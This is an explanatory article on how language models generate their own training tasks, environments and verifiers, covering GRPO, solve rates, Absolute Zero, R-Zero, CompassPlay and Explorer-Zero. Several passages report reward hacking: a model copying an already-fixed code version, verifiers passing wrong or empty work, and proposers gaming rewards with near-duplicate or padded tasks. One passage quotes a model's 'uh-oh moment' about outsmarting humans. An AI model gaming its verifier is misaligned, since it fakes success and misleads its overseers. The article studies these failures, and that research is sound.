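# Automated generation of training tasks and environments by language models

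## What a training environment contains and which parts a model can generate

Automated environment generation means using language models to produce the material that language models train on: practice problems, the software in which a model works on them, and the code that grades the results. It is meant to relieve a shortage of such material. AI companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training updates the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, started the current wave with mathematics and coding problems, whose answers a program can check. Companies have since moved on to office work and web applications, which a model can practise only inside working software. People have built much of that software and its problems by hand, at roughly $200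 to $2,000 per problem, according to industry staff interviewed by Barber and Denain for the research group Epoch AI.

### One booking, taken apart

A day spa booking task from Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (2026), a collection of practice problems for models that use software tools, illustrates the parts of a training environment. A customer called Sarah wants a Swedish massage from any available therapist who does massage, and she does not want to be asked which one.

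This example runs on a small database of services, therapists and appointments. The database's contents at any moment are the state. The model can take three actions: list the services, list the therapists, and book an appointment. The booking function checks that the therapist is free and does that kind of treatment, then marks the therapist as taken and adds a row to the appointments table. Sarah's message is the instruction. The verifier is a few lines of Python that go through the appointments and return 1 if Sarah has a booked appointment for the right service, and 0 if she doesn't. The model's politeness and reasoning don't affect the score.

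An environment consists of a state, a set of actions, and rules for what each action changes. A task is a goal set inside that environment, together with the verifier that grades it. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), instead follows the older reinforcement learning convention of counting the reward as part of the environment. It formally defines an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state after an action, a reward function, and a rule for what the model observes. (In the spa example, the model sees only what the three functions return, not the whole database.) Keeping the grading separate is useful in practice because one imitation spreadsheet program can hold hundreds of tasks, each with its own verifier, and a model may be able to write the program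 but not the verifier, or the reverse.

Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a project that builds imitation applications, gives three reasons not to train a model on a real spa's booking system. Every attempt would write to a real account, nobody can reset the system between attempts, and its true state is hidden behind the screen, so training needs a copy that the model can damage several thousand times.

Some verifiers query a database, some run a test suite, and some are language models that grade against a written rubric. Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, considers the rubric kind easier to write but also easier to exploit. A model that exploits a verifier gets the reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good environment. One of their examples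 is a model that has to fix a bug in a code repository and looks up the later version where programmers had already fixed it.

### Eight attempts at the same task

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. A single reward of 1 or 0 provides little information, so group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares rollouts of the same task.

Suppose a model tries Sarah's booking eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus that mean, so the two successes get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. Training makes a rollout's words and actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a strength proportional to the advantage's size.

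If all eight rollouts succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight fail, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. In either case, the company pays for eight rollouts that contribute nothing to the update.

| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | p(1−p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.109 |
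| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |

The last column is the variance of the reward. A reward of either 0 or 1 has variance p(1−p), where p is the solve rate, the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. The variance is highest at p = 0.5 and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For two successes in eight attempts, this changes the advantages from +0.75 and −0.25 to about +1.73 and −0.58. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, dropped the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, the signal from a task with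 success rate p scales with p(1−p) without the division and with the square root of p(1−p) with it. In both cases, the signal is zero at p = 0 and p = 1.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability*, proved that, under some assumptions about the gradients, the improvement from one training step has an upper bound proportional to p(1−p). Before each training step, they also drew a pool of questions, typically four times as many as they needed, had the model attempt each one eight times, and kept the questions with the highest p(1−p). A small model training on competition mathematics then matched the best accuracy of an ordinary run in 3.2 times fewer steps, and finished at 24.9% instead of 22.8%. With GRPO, on a different set of questions, the speed-up was 1.5 times. These gains are moderate, and the speed-ups count only training steps, not the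 extra sampling.

An upper bound also doesn't guarantee that the model will learn anything. A model guessing the results of coin tosses has a solve rate of 0.5, which gives the highest possible variance, but it has nothing to learn. A verifier that accepted and rejected work at random would produce the same solve rate. So a good solve rate is a reason to keep a task only if the verifier is sound.

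Very hard tasks take a lot of compute for a related reason. At a solve rate of 2%, a group of eight rollouts contains no success about 85% of the time. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a solve rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, both to avoid this and because a task nobody has ever solved may be impossible.

The shortage is permanent because a task's solve rate, p, depends on the model as well as the task. As the model improves, p approaches 1 on its existing tasks, and they stop contributing to training. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A fixed pool therefore runs out of useful tasks, and training needs a steady supply of new ones near the limit of what the current model can do.

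### What the basic checks catch

Generated tasks often fail because of basic faults rather than excessive difficulty. For example, the database may contain no massage therapist, or the verifier may crash. Prime Intellect guards against this with a reference solution, a known way of completing the task, which for Sarah is a list of three function calls. The verifier must return 0 on the untouched database (the no-op check) and 1 after a replay of the reference solution. Together, these checks catch impossible tasks, verifiers that reject or accept everything, and tasks that are already complete at the start.

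Prime Intellect calls this only a structural soundness check, which is fair, because the two checks establish how the verifier treats two of a very large number of possible end states. Sarah's verifier returns 1 if it finds her massage in the table. A rollout that booked the massage and also added a facial she never asked for would earn full reward, provided the spa had a therapist free to give the facial. This would be a false positive, where the verifier accepts wrong work. The checks can also miss false negatives, where the verifier rejects correct work. If the verifier had required the particular therapist in the reference solution, both checks would still have passed, but a rollout that chose another qualified therapist would have scored 0, even though Sarah had said that anyone would do.

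The gap that allows an unwanted facial is fairly harmless, since a model is unlikely to book one, but other gaps are worse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) gives an example from numerical code. The function relu returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero for negative ones. If the tests use only negative inputs, a program that always returns zero gets full marks. Such a verifier is useless, even though it passes the reference solution and fails an empty file.

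Tasks made by people can have the same problems. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of software repairs in which the tests fail before the real fix and pass after it, so both checks hold by design, and people also vetted the tests. Yet agents passed 5.2% of its tasks with incorrect patches, according to earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite. Zhu and colleagues themselves report that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks in the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. Some customers in τ-bench ask for things that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right outcome is then to change nothing. A no-op check would flag these tasks, but they are sensible, and discarding them would remove a skill worth training. They need a verifier that also checks what the agent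 told the customer.

Finding a verifier's false positives before training begins requires testing it on solutions already known to be wrong. A language model can write wrong solutions, but they may not include all the kinds of errors that the verifier would accept.

### Three jobs to hand over

Making a task involves proposing the goal, building the environment and writing the verifier. A generator is a model that does at least one of these jobs. Existing systems differ in which ones the model does.

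SWE-smith, for example, takes an existing code repository and alters it until a previously passing test fails. Programmers wrote the software and the tests, and only the fault is new. In General Agent, a single model, GLM-5.1, wrote the spa's database, its functions, Sarah's request, the reference solution and the verifier. This approach is much easier to extend to a new subject because nothing has to exist beforehand. It also weakens the reference-solution check, because GLM-5.1 can make the same mistake about how something works in both the solution and the verifier, and the faulty solution will then pass.

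Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, ran into this problem with self-play, in which a proposer sets tasks and a solver attempts them. Their proposer and solver shared the same weights, so there was no reason to trust the proposer's answer over the solver's. For arithmetic and algebra, they rewarded whichever answer most of the solver's attempts agreed on. For programming, they had the proposer write five unit tests per problem, reasoning that testing a program is often easier than writing it. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication rose from 79% to 95% in a model with 3 billion parameters, and a coding model of the same size went from 32% to 39% on competition problems. A model can therefore still improve with an imperfect verifier, but a majority vote helps only where the majority tends to be right, because it also rewards any mistake the model makes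 in most of its attempts.

Researchers had automated the design of tasks well before language models could write software. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) split one agent into Alice, who set a task by carrying it out in a small simulated world, and Bob, who had to repeat or undo what she had done. Alice got more reward the longer Bob took compared with her, which pushed her towards the simplest tasks that Bob could not yet do. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) generated obstacle courses for a two-legged walker by varying stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness. It admitted a new course only if a current walker scored between 50 and 300 on it, where 230 counted as a solution. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues,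 2020) introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" for the general problem, in which developers supply an environment with free parameters and an algorithm chooses the settings. Its own algorithm favoured mazes in which one agent did well and another did badly, so it got no reward for an impossible maze. In all of this work, people had written the simulator and the rule for success, and both were fixed and correct, so the search could produce a task that was too hard or too dull but not one with a broken verifier. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) weakened that protection by having a language model write the code and the reward function for each new world, though still on top of an existing physics simulator.

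### Counting environments

If a model can do all three jobs, the supply of environments is limited mainly by computing power. According to *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026), generating environments in bulk moves the bottleneck from how many exist to what each one contains. One concern is that those contents come from the generator. A spa environment written by a language model reflects that model's idea of a spa, and its verifier rejects only the kinds of error that the model wrote checks for. It is unclear whether automation makes counts of hand-built environments irrelevant or whether generated environments inherit the limits of the models that made them.

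Transfer, meaning improvement on tasks or benchmarks that nobody used or imitated in training, is better evidence of an environment's quality than rising reward during training, because a solver can reach a perfect score on a faulty verifier. A model can also improve greatly on generated tasks with little transfer. Zhang gives the example of Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks for models. Reinforcement learning on its tasks produced strong gains on other tasks from the same generator. On the human-written benchmark TerminalBench 2.0, however, a small model barely improved unless it had first learned to operate the terminal from worked examples.

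## Absolute Zero: a model that sets and solves its own coding problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model to propose and solve its own tasks, using a Python interpreter to supply the correct answers. The model sees no human-written problems during this training. Zhao and colleagues tested it on human-written coding and mathematics benchmarks, so the scores measure how well its training transfers to those problems.

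### One round of the loop

The proposer first writes a short Python program and an input for it. Its prompt contains a few of its earlier tasks and asks for something different. The training software runs the program and discards the proposal if the program crashes, returns nothing or uses a package on a list of risky ones. It then runs the program a second time and discards the proposal if the output changes, because a random program has no single right answer. If the proposal passes these checks, the program's output becomes the correct answer.

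A task therefore has three parts: a program, an input and an output. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing.

One program the model proposed takes a list of numbers and a target. It computes the running totals of the list, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and the target 5, the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, and the program returns 1 because 6 − 1 = 5. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program, the list and the target, and has to predict the output.

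In an abduction task, the solver gets the program and its output, here 1, and has to find an input that produces it. In the attempt that Zhao and colleagues print, the model first tried [1, 2] with target 1, but the running totals, 1 and 3, differ by 2. After several more failures it tried [2, −1, 1] with target 1. The running totals are now 2, 1 and 2, the last two differ by 1, and the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but the answer counted because the interpreter checks only that the solver's input gives the right output.

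An induction task hides the program. The proposer takes an existing program and writes several inputs and a short description, and the interpreter computes the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also produces the right outputs for the hidden half. If the visible pairs were the two above, which both have the output 1, a program that always returns 1 would fit them. It would fail on a hidden pair such as [3, 4] with target 4, where the right output is 3.

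The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. Training updates the shared weights using the rewards from both roles. It compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, rather than comparing rollouts of the same question as GRPO does.

### What the proposer earns

If s is the solver's solve rate on a proposed task, the proposer's reward is:

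- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − s otherwise

A task the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and one it gets right three quarters of the time earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Tasks with a solve rate of 0 or 1 earn nothing. A proposal that fails the interpreter's checks earns −1.

The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. The variance of the solver's reward, p(1−p), is the same at solve rates (p) of 0.25 and 0.75, but the proposer's reward is three times as large at 0.25.

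Training the proposer also helped less than one might expect from the design. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model only as a solver and prompted it for new tasks, its overall score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training both roles raised it to 46.8. Most of the gain came from practising on tasks with reliable answers, which did not require a trained proposer.

### The 2025 scores

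The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and a version of it with extra pretraining on code. Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on problems collected by people. These included Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained on mathematics, and AceCoder, trained on programming.

| Starting model | Further training | Human-curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
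|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

Absolute Zero beat the best earlier model overall, by 50.4 to 48.6, but the two were trained from different starting models. When training started from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, Open-Reasoner-Zero's human-curated problems worked better than self-play. Several models trained on such problems also stayed ahead in mathematics, with scores of up to 45.8. More surprisingly, the coder version of Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points in mathematics after training only on small Python puzzles. Some of this gain may reflect ability that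 the model already had but that its earlier scores did not fully show. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B released by its developers scored 46.7 overall, almost the same as Absolute Zero trained from the plain version.

Larger coder models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for the versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B, which started much lower, gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human-curated mathematics problems. These are all small models from 2024, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to what the method would do for a current frontier model.

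The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". While working on one task, it wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers saw several such passages and concluded that this kind of training still needs human oversight. It is hard to conclude much from a few passages, particularly without knowing how often the untrained model writes similar ones. But the reward depended only on the answer and its format, so nothing in the training discouraged such reasoning.

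### Taking a vote when there is no interpreter

Running a program can't settle most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made self-play work on written mathematics problems by treating the solver's most common answer as correct. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen and colleagues) did the same for arithmetic and algebra.

R-Zero starts with two copies of one model, a proposer and a solver, and trains them alternately. The proposer writes a question, and the solver answers it ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer receives a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. To build the solver's training set, R-Zero samples 8,000 questions from the proposer and keeps those for which three to seven of the ten answers match the most common one. The solver receives a reward of 1 for matching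 the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues used a cruder rule, under which the proposer earns 1 unless the answers are all the same or all different. The table compares the three rewards before any penalties. For Absolute Zero, p is the true solve rate, while for the two voting systems it is only the level of agreement, which can't be 0 because the most common answer always has at least one vote.

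| p | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning Language Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Voting can give a question the wrong label. Suppose the right answer is 15, but four of ten answers are 12, three are 15, and the other three are all different. R-Zero keeps this question, labels it 12, and trains the solver away from the correct answer.

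Chen and colleagues print a sample that shows how such an error could spread. Their proposer began with sums like 563 + 247 − 189 and by step 20 had moved on to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as about 3.69, dropped the decimal part, and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct such a mistake if the model makes it consistently.

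Part of their gains came from the solver learning to format its answers correctly. As a control, they rewarded the solver only for putting its answer in the right format. On linear equations, this alone raised accuracy from 44% to 55%, compared with 60% for the majority-vote reward, so formatting accounted for most of the improvement. On three-digit multiplication, it accounted for less than a quarter of the gain.

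### Harder questions, worse labels

Huang and colleagues measured how often R-Zero's majority answers were right, using 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. In a second check, they used Gemini as the judge and included a fourth round. The scores below are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, which scored 42.6 before training.

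| Round | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not measured | 42.2% | 46.5 |

The two judges disagree by 8 to 14 points and both can make mistakes, so the exact levels are uncertain, but the decline is clear in both. The questions also got harder. The solver from round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's.

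The solver's answers agree less often on harder questions, and R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when only half of them agree. The filter then removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, which probably have the most reliable labels. R-Zero therefore draws its training signal from the questions where its labels are least reliable. Absolute Zero avoids this conflict because the interpreter's answer to a program is just as reliable when the solver fails nine times out of ten.

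The solver kept improving until round three even though about half of its labels were wrong. Then it got worse, as did the models of every other size that Huang and colleagues tried. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked at 27.4 after the first round and had fallen to about 25 by the third. Larger models began to decline later.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause. The smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 48.8%, so no single threshold applies to every model. Label errors could still be the main cause, because a small model may tolerate fewer of them.

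Huang and colleagues also tried using one set of weights for both roles, as Absolute Zero does. Performance then peaked in the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of the labels were correct, compared with 48.8% for separate models. They suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote. Sharing weights is less risky in Absolute Zero because the solver's confidence doesn't affect the answer key.

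Despite this, R-Zero scored higher than Absolute Zero in mathematics in Huang and colleagues' comparison, by about three points with Qwen3-4B-Base and one point with the 8-billion-parameter version. But R-Zero was trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, and the comparison used R-Zero's third round, the best one for the smaller model. Training on the tested subject with a noisy verifier can give better results than training on a related subject with a sound one, at least for a few rounds.

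### Running out of new questions

The other possible cause is repetition. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examined what R-Zero's proposer wrote over successive rounds. The penalty for repetition kept falling, which should have meant more variety, but actual repetition rose. R-Zero compares only the wording of questions within a single batch, so its proposer can avoid the penalty by returning to an old question in a later round, or by changing a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that uses the same arithmetic.

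R-Diverse stores the questions from earlier rounds and penalizes new ones that resemble them. To compare questions, it also has a coding model translate each one into a short program, which leaves out story details such as chickens or cars. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the mathematics score reached 50.7 after three rounds and 52.6 after five, while R-Zero's drifted back towards the untrained model's score. R-Diverse still labels questions by majority vote, so this is fairly good evidence that repetition causes much of R-Zero's decline. But R-Diverse also mixes old questions back into the solver's training, which could improve the score by itself.

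*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (April 2026) similarly found that the proposer stops producing usefully different questions early on, and that standard measures of word variety don't detect this. Its remedy is to bar the proposer from using a random set of words in each batch.

Voting can also narrow the range of the solver's answers. It gives the most common answer the full reward and every other answer nothing, so each update makes that answer more common. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Self-Evolution of MLLMs via Continuous Softened Retracing reSampling* (2026) argues mathematically that this happens, and that it happens more slowly if the reward rises smoothly with an answer's frequency. With such a reward, the three attempts that correctly answered 15 in the example above would earn some reward.

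Scores can rise rather than decline over five rounds of self-play, though five rounds is still a short run. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that read images, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five.

### Paying for difficulty

Rewarding a proposer only when the solver fails does not train it to write useful tasks, because impossible questions, ambiguous questions and questions with a wrong answer key all receive the maximum reward. *CompassPlay* (2026) lists Language Self-Play, a 2025 method by Kuba, Gu and colleagues, among the methods that reward tasks on which the solver fails.

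Absolute Zero prevents the worst of this by giving no reward at a solve rate of 0, and the interpreter rules out wrong answer keys. But in a hypothetical case, the proposer could write a program that scrambles a number thousands of times and returns the last digit. The program runs and gives the same output twice, but the solver can only guess. One guess in ten succeeds, so the proposer gets a reward of 0.9, close to the maximum, for a task that teaches the solver nothing. The reward depends only on the solve rate, so a task that is hard for a good reason could get the same score.

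*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps R-Zero's reward and adds a term for disagreement among several variants of the solver. This uses more information than a single solver's agreement with itself, but it still measures how the solvers respond to a question rather than whether they would learn anything from it.

The direct way to find that out is to train a copy of the solver on some tasks and see if it improves. A method called SOAR does this, at a high price: in CompassPlay's reimplementation, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. CompassPlay estimates the improvement instead. It computes a gradient for each proposed task, which is a list of numbers, one per weight, describing how to change the weights to make a verified solution to that task more likely. It computes another gradient for a reference set of problems that represent what the solver should get better at. For a small training step of size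 η, the expected improvement on the reference set is approximately

η × (g · g_ref),

where g is the task's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A task could score well on this simply by having a large gradient, so CompassPlay divides by the lengths of both lists. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 to 1.

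Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (1, 0). Task A has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, so its cosine with the reference is 3/5 = 0.6. Task B has the gradient (0, 5), so its cosine is 0. If the solver gets each task right a quarter of the time, Absolute Zero gives a reward of 0.75 for each task, while CompassPlay gives 0.6 for A and 0 for B. CompassPlay gives this reward only for tasks that the solver gets right on some attempts but not others.

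In the coding version, the reference set is 32 problems from the training part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with their known solutions. The proposer never sees this set. CompassPlay trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B for 200 steps, three times with each reward. With CompassPlay's reward, average coding accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 56.9% with Absolute Zero's, and mathematics accuracy was 50.4%, compared with 47.7%.

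The coding gain is small but looks real. The mathematics gain of 2.65 points is less certain, since the standard deviation between CompassPlay's three runs was 2.87. Computing gradients also raises the compute for each run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. When both methods get 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay's lead shrinks to about one point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The mathematics benchmarks were also closer to CompassPlay's training than to its rival's, because mathematics problems had guided CompassPlay's choice of tasks.

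*CompassPlay* also repeated the test of training only the solver. Compared with training Absolute Zero's proposer as well, that single run scored slightly higher in mathematics (48.0% against 47.7%) and about two points lower in coding, at 55.0%. Huang and colleagues found that training the proposer helped more in R-Zero, where using an untrained proposer produced roughly a third of the mathematics gain for the 4-billion-parameter model and two thirds for the 8-billion-parameter one. Learning to choose tasks can help, but a reward for difficulty captures only part of what makes a task useful.

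CompassPlay's own reward proved exploitable in a second set of experiments, which used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The reference there was the solver's own proof of a theorem in the proposer's prompt. The easiest way to match that proof's gradient is to propose the same theorem again, and by iteration 75, 96% of eligible proposals were near-copies, many differing from the original only in their names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced copying to below 0.5%. With that fix, CompassPlay took 93 iterations to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, and it used 40% fewer GPU-hours. However, each method was run only once, and the final totals were close, at 2,031 theorems against 2,010.

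### How much human work is left in "zero data"

"Zero data" is accurate in the narrow sense that Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning uses no tasks or answers collected by people. It starts from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have begun without it.

People supplied everything around the loop, though. The pretrained model had already learned programming and mathematics from a huge amount of text, mostly written by humans, and the results depended heavily on that model, as the gap between Qwen and Llama shows. People also wrote the Python interpreter, chose the three task types, set the reward formula and listed the forbidden packages. They wrote the benchmarks needed to tell whether the solver was improving in general or only on its own puzzles. Chen and colleagues admit that they had to revise their prompts by hand to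 get usable questions.

In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ask what people must keep supplying during training. They count objectives, initial data, tools and environments as human contributions that can remain when nobody writes individual tasks. By that standard, Absolute Zero removes a lot of recurring human work, but someone still has to build an environment where answers can be checked.

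Some later work uses human examples again. CompassPlay needs its 32 solved problems, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds human-written examples to R-Zero's proposer prompts and to the solver's training pool. Huang and colleagues found that adding R-Zero to training on labelled mathematics problems gave 2.35 points more than the labelled problems alone for the 4-billion-parameter model, and 3.69 points more for the 8-billion-parameter one.

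The interpreter also limits what the model can practise. It can run a short, deterministic program and return the result, but it doesn't simulate customers or a calendar, or keep a lasting record of bookings. Other systems base generated tasks on richer material. For example, SPICE uses documents, SWE-smith uses existing software, and Explorer-Zero uses environments whose state changes as the model acts.

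## Explorer-Zero: getting more tasks out of an environment that people built

Absolute Zero's interpreter keeps no state after running a program. In a shopping app, each action changes what the next one can do, and the opening screen doesn't show which goals are reachable, so a proposer might propose returning an order that doesn't exist. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the proposer carry out a task first and then describe it, so every task has at least one known solution.

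Explorer-Zero used three environments that people had built. ALFWorld is a household described in text, where an agent moves, cleans and heats objects. ScienceWorld is a similar text simulation for simple science experiments. AppWorld imitates everyday apps such as Amazon and Spotify, which an agent controls by writing code. AppWorld's creators took five months to produce its data.

### From an emptied cart to a graded task

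In one AppWorld example, the proposer logged in to a user's Amazon account and looked through the orders, cart and wish list. It emptied the cart, then called a tool named "subtask" with a short description of what it had done. Next it tried to create a reminder in Todoist, a to-do-list app. The first two attempts failed, one because of a wrong parameter name and the other because of an invalid project number. The third added a reminder to the Inbox project, due on 25 May 2023, to review expensive Amazon purchases. The proposer recorded this as another subtask, then wrote an instruction to empty the cart and create the reminder.

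At each "subtask" call, the training software saves a checkpoint, a record of how the environment differs from its starting state. It saves the final state the same way. It then resets AppWorld, gives a solver only the instruction, and compares the results. A solver that ends with the same changes in the relevant apps scores 1. Otherwise, it scores the fraction of checkpoints it reached at any point, so a solver that empties the cart but never creates the reminder scores 1/2. If a subtask only looks something up, the checkpoint is the call and the value it returned, and the solver has to reproduce both.

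This check needs no learned judge, because a program can compare two states and the environment's own code produced the right answer. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the comparison ignores which of several identical objects the solver used, so using apple 2 counts the same as using apple 1.

An instruction may leave out details of the recorded state, and the comparison can't detect this. For example, the proposer put the reminder in the Inbox, but the instruction doesn't mention the Inbox. If the comparison includes the project, a solver that sensibly chose a different project would fail, giving a false negative. Explorer-Zero's filter checks that every app or object named in an instruction appeared in the proposer's actions, but it doesn't check for missing details.

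### Credit for part of a task

Checkpoints also help when every rollout in a group fails, which would otherwise give GRPO no training signal. Larger groups are an alternative, but they take much more compute. At a solve rate of 1%, each task would need 299 rollouts, rather than the 16 that Explorer-Zero uses, to bring the chance that all of them fail below 5%.

Suppose all 16 rollouts fail at the Amazon task, but four empty the cart. Those four get a reward of 0.5 and the other twelve get 0, so the mean is 0.125. Before any division by the standard deviation, the four have an advantage of +0.375 and the other twelve have −0.125. If only complete success earned a reward, all 16 advantages would be zero.

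More generally, let q_j be the probability that a failed rollout reaches exactly j of the K checkpoints. If all G rollouts in a group fail, the probability that their rewards are all equal is

q_0^G + q_1^G + … + q_K^G.

If nine in ten failures reach no checkpoint and the rest reach one, the chance that 16 independent failures all earn the same reward is 0.9¹⁶ + 0.1¹⁶, or about 0.19, compared with 1 when there is no partial credit. By the end of training on AppWorld, about 22% of rollouts earned nothing with checkpoints, compared with about 39% without them.

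However, a failed rollout can earn full reward under this formula by reaching every checkpoint, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In an ALFWorld example, the proposer cooled a plate in the fridge, recorded that as its only checkpoint, and then put the plate in a cabinet. A solver that cools the plate and stops has reached one checkpoint out of one, so it earns 1, the same as for the whole task. Counting the final state as another checkpoint would fix this, since cooling the plate would then earn only 1/2.

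The proposer's reward has a similar weakness. It uses the same difficulty formula as R-Zero, which peaks at a solve rate of 0.5, and adds 0.3 for each distinct checkpoint and 0.3 for each type of action. The plate task has one checkpoint and uses five types of action, so it earns 1.8 in bonuses, while the difficulty term is worth at most 1. A task can therefore earn a good reward even if no solver completes it.

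The proposer's tasks had a smaller share of irrelevant steps when it earned rewards for checkpoints. Liu and colleagues measured this by tracing which AppWorld calls contributed to the final result. Some padding still got through. For example, one proposal counted logging in to Spotify as a checkpoint, which the prompt forbids but the filter doesn't catch.

### Results with and without human-written tasks

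The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters and, on AppWorld, also one with 30 billion. They compared Explorer-Zero with R-Zero, adapted to treat the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct, and with Self-Challenging, which Zhou, Levine and colleagues introduced in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025). In Self-Challenging, a fixed model explores an environment and writes both the tasks and their verifiers. The scores are success rates on each benchmark's human-made test tasks.

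| Training | ALFWorld, 4B | ScienceWorld, 4B | AppWorld, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.14 | 7.03 | 25.15 |
| R-Zero | 24.28 | 24.76 | 47.32 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.40 | 35.69 | 51.93 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.07 | 42.92 | 59.67 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.71 | 49.63 | 62.65 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.57 | 63.26 | 69.20 |

On AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came within three points of training on human-written tasks. The standard deviations were 3.1 and 1.8 points and came from repeated evaluations rather than repeated training runs, so it is hard to say whether the difference is real. The gap was smallest on AppWorld. Training on human-written tasks scored almost 11 points higher on ALFWorld and almost 7 points higher on ScienceWorld.

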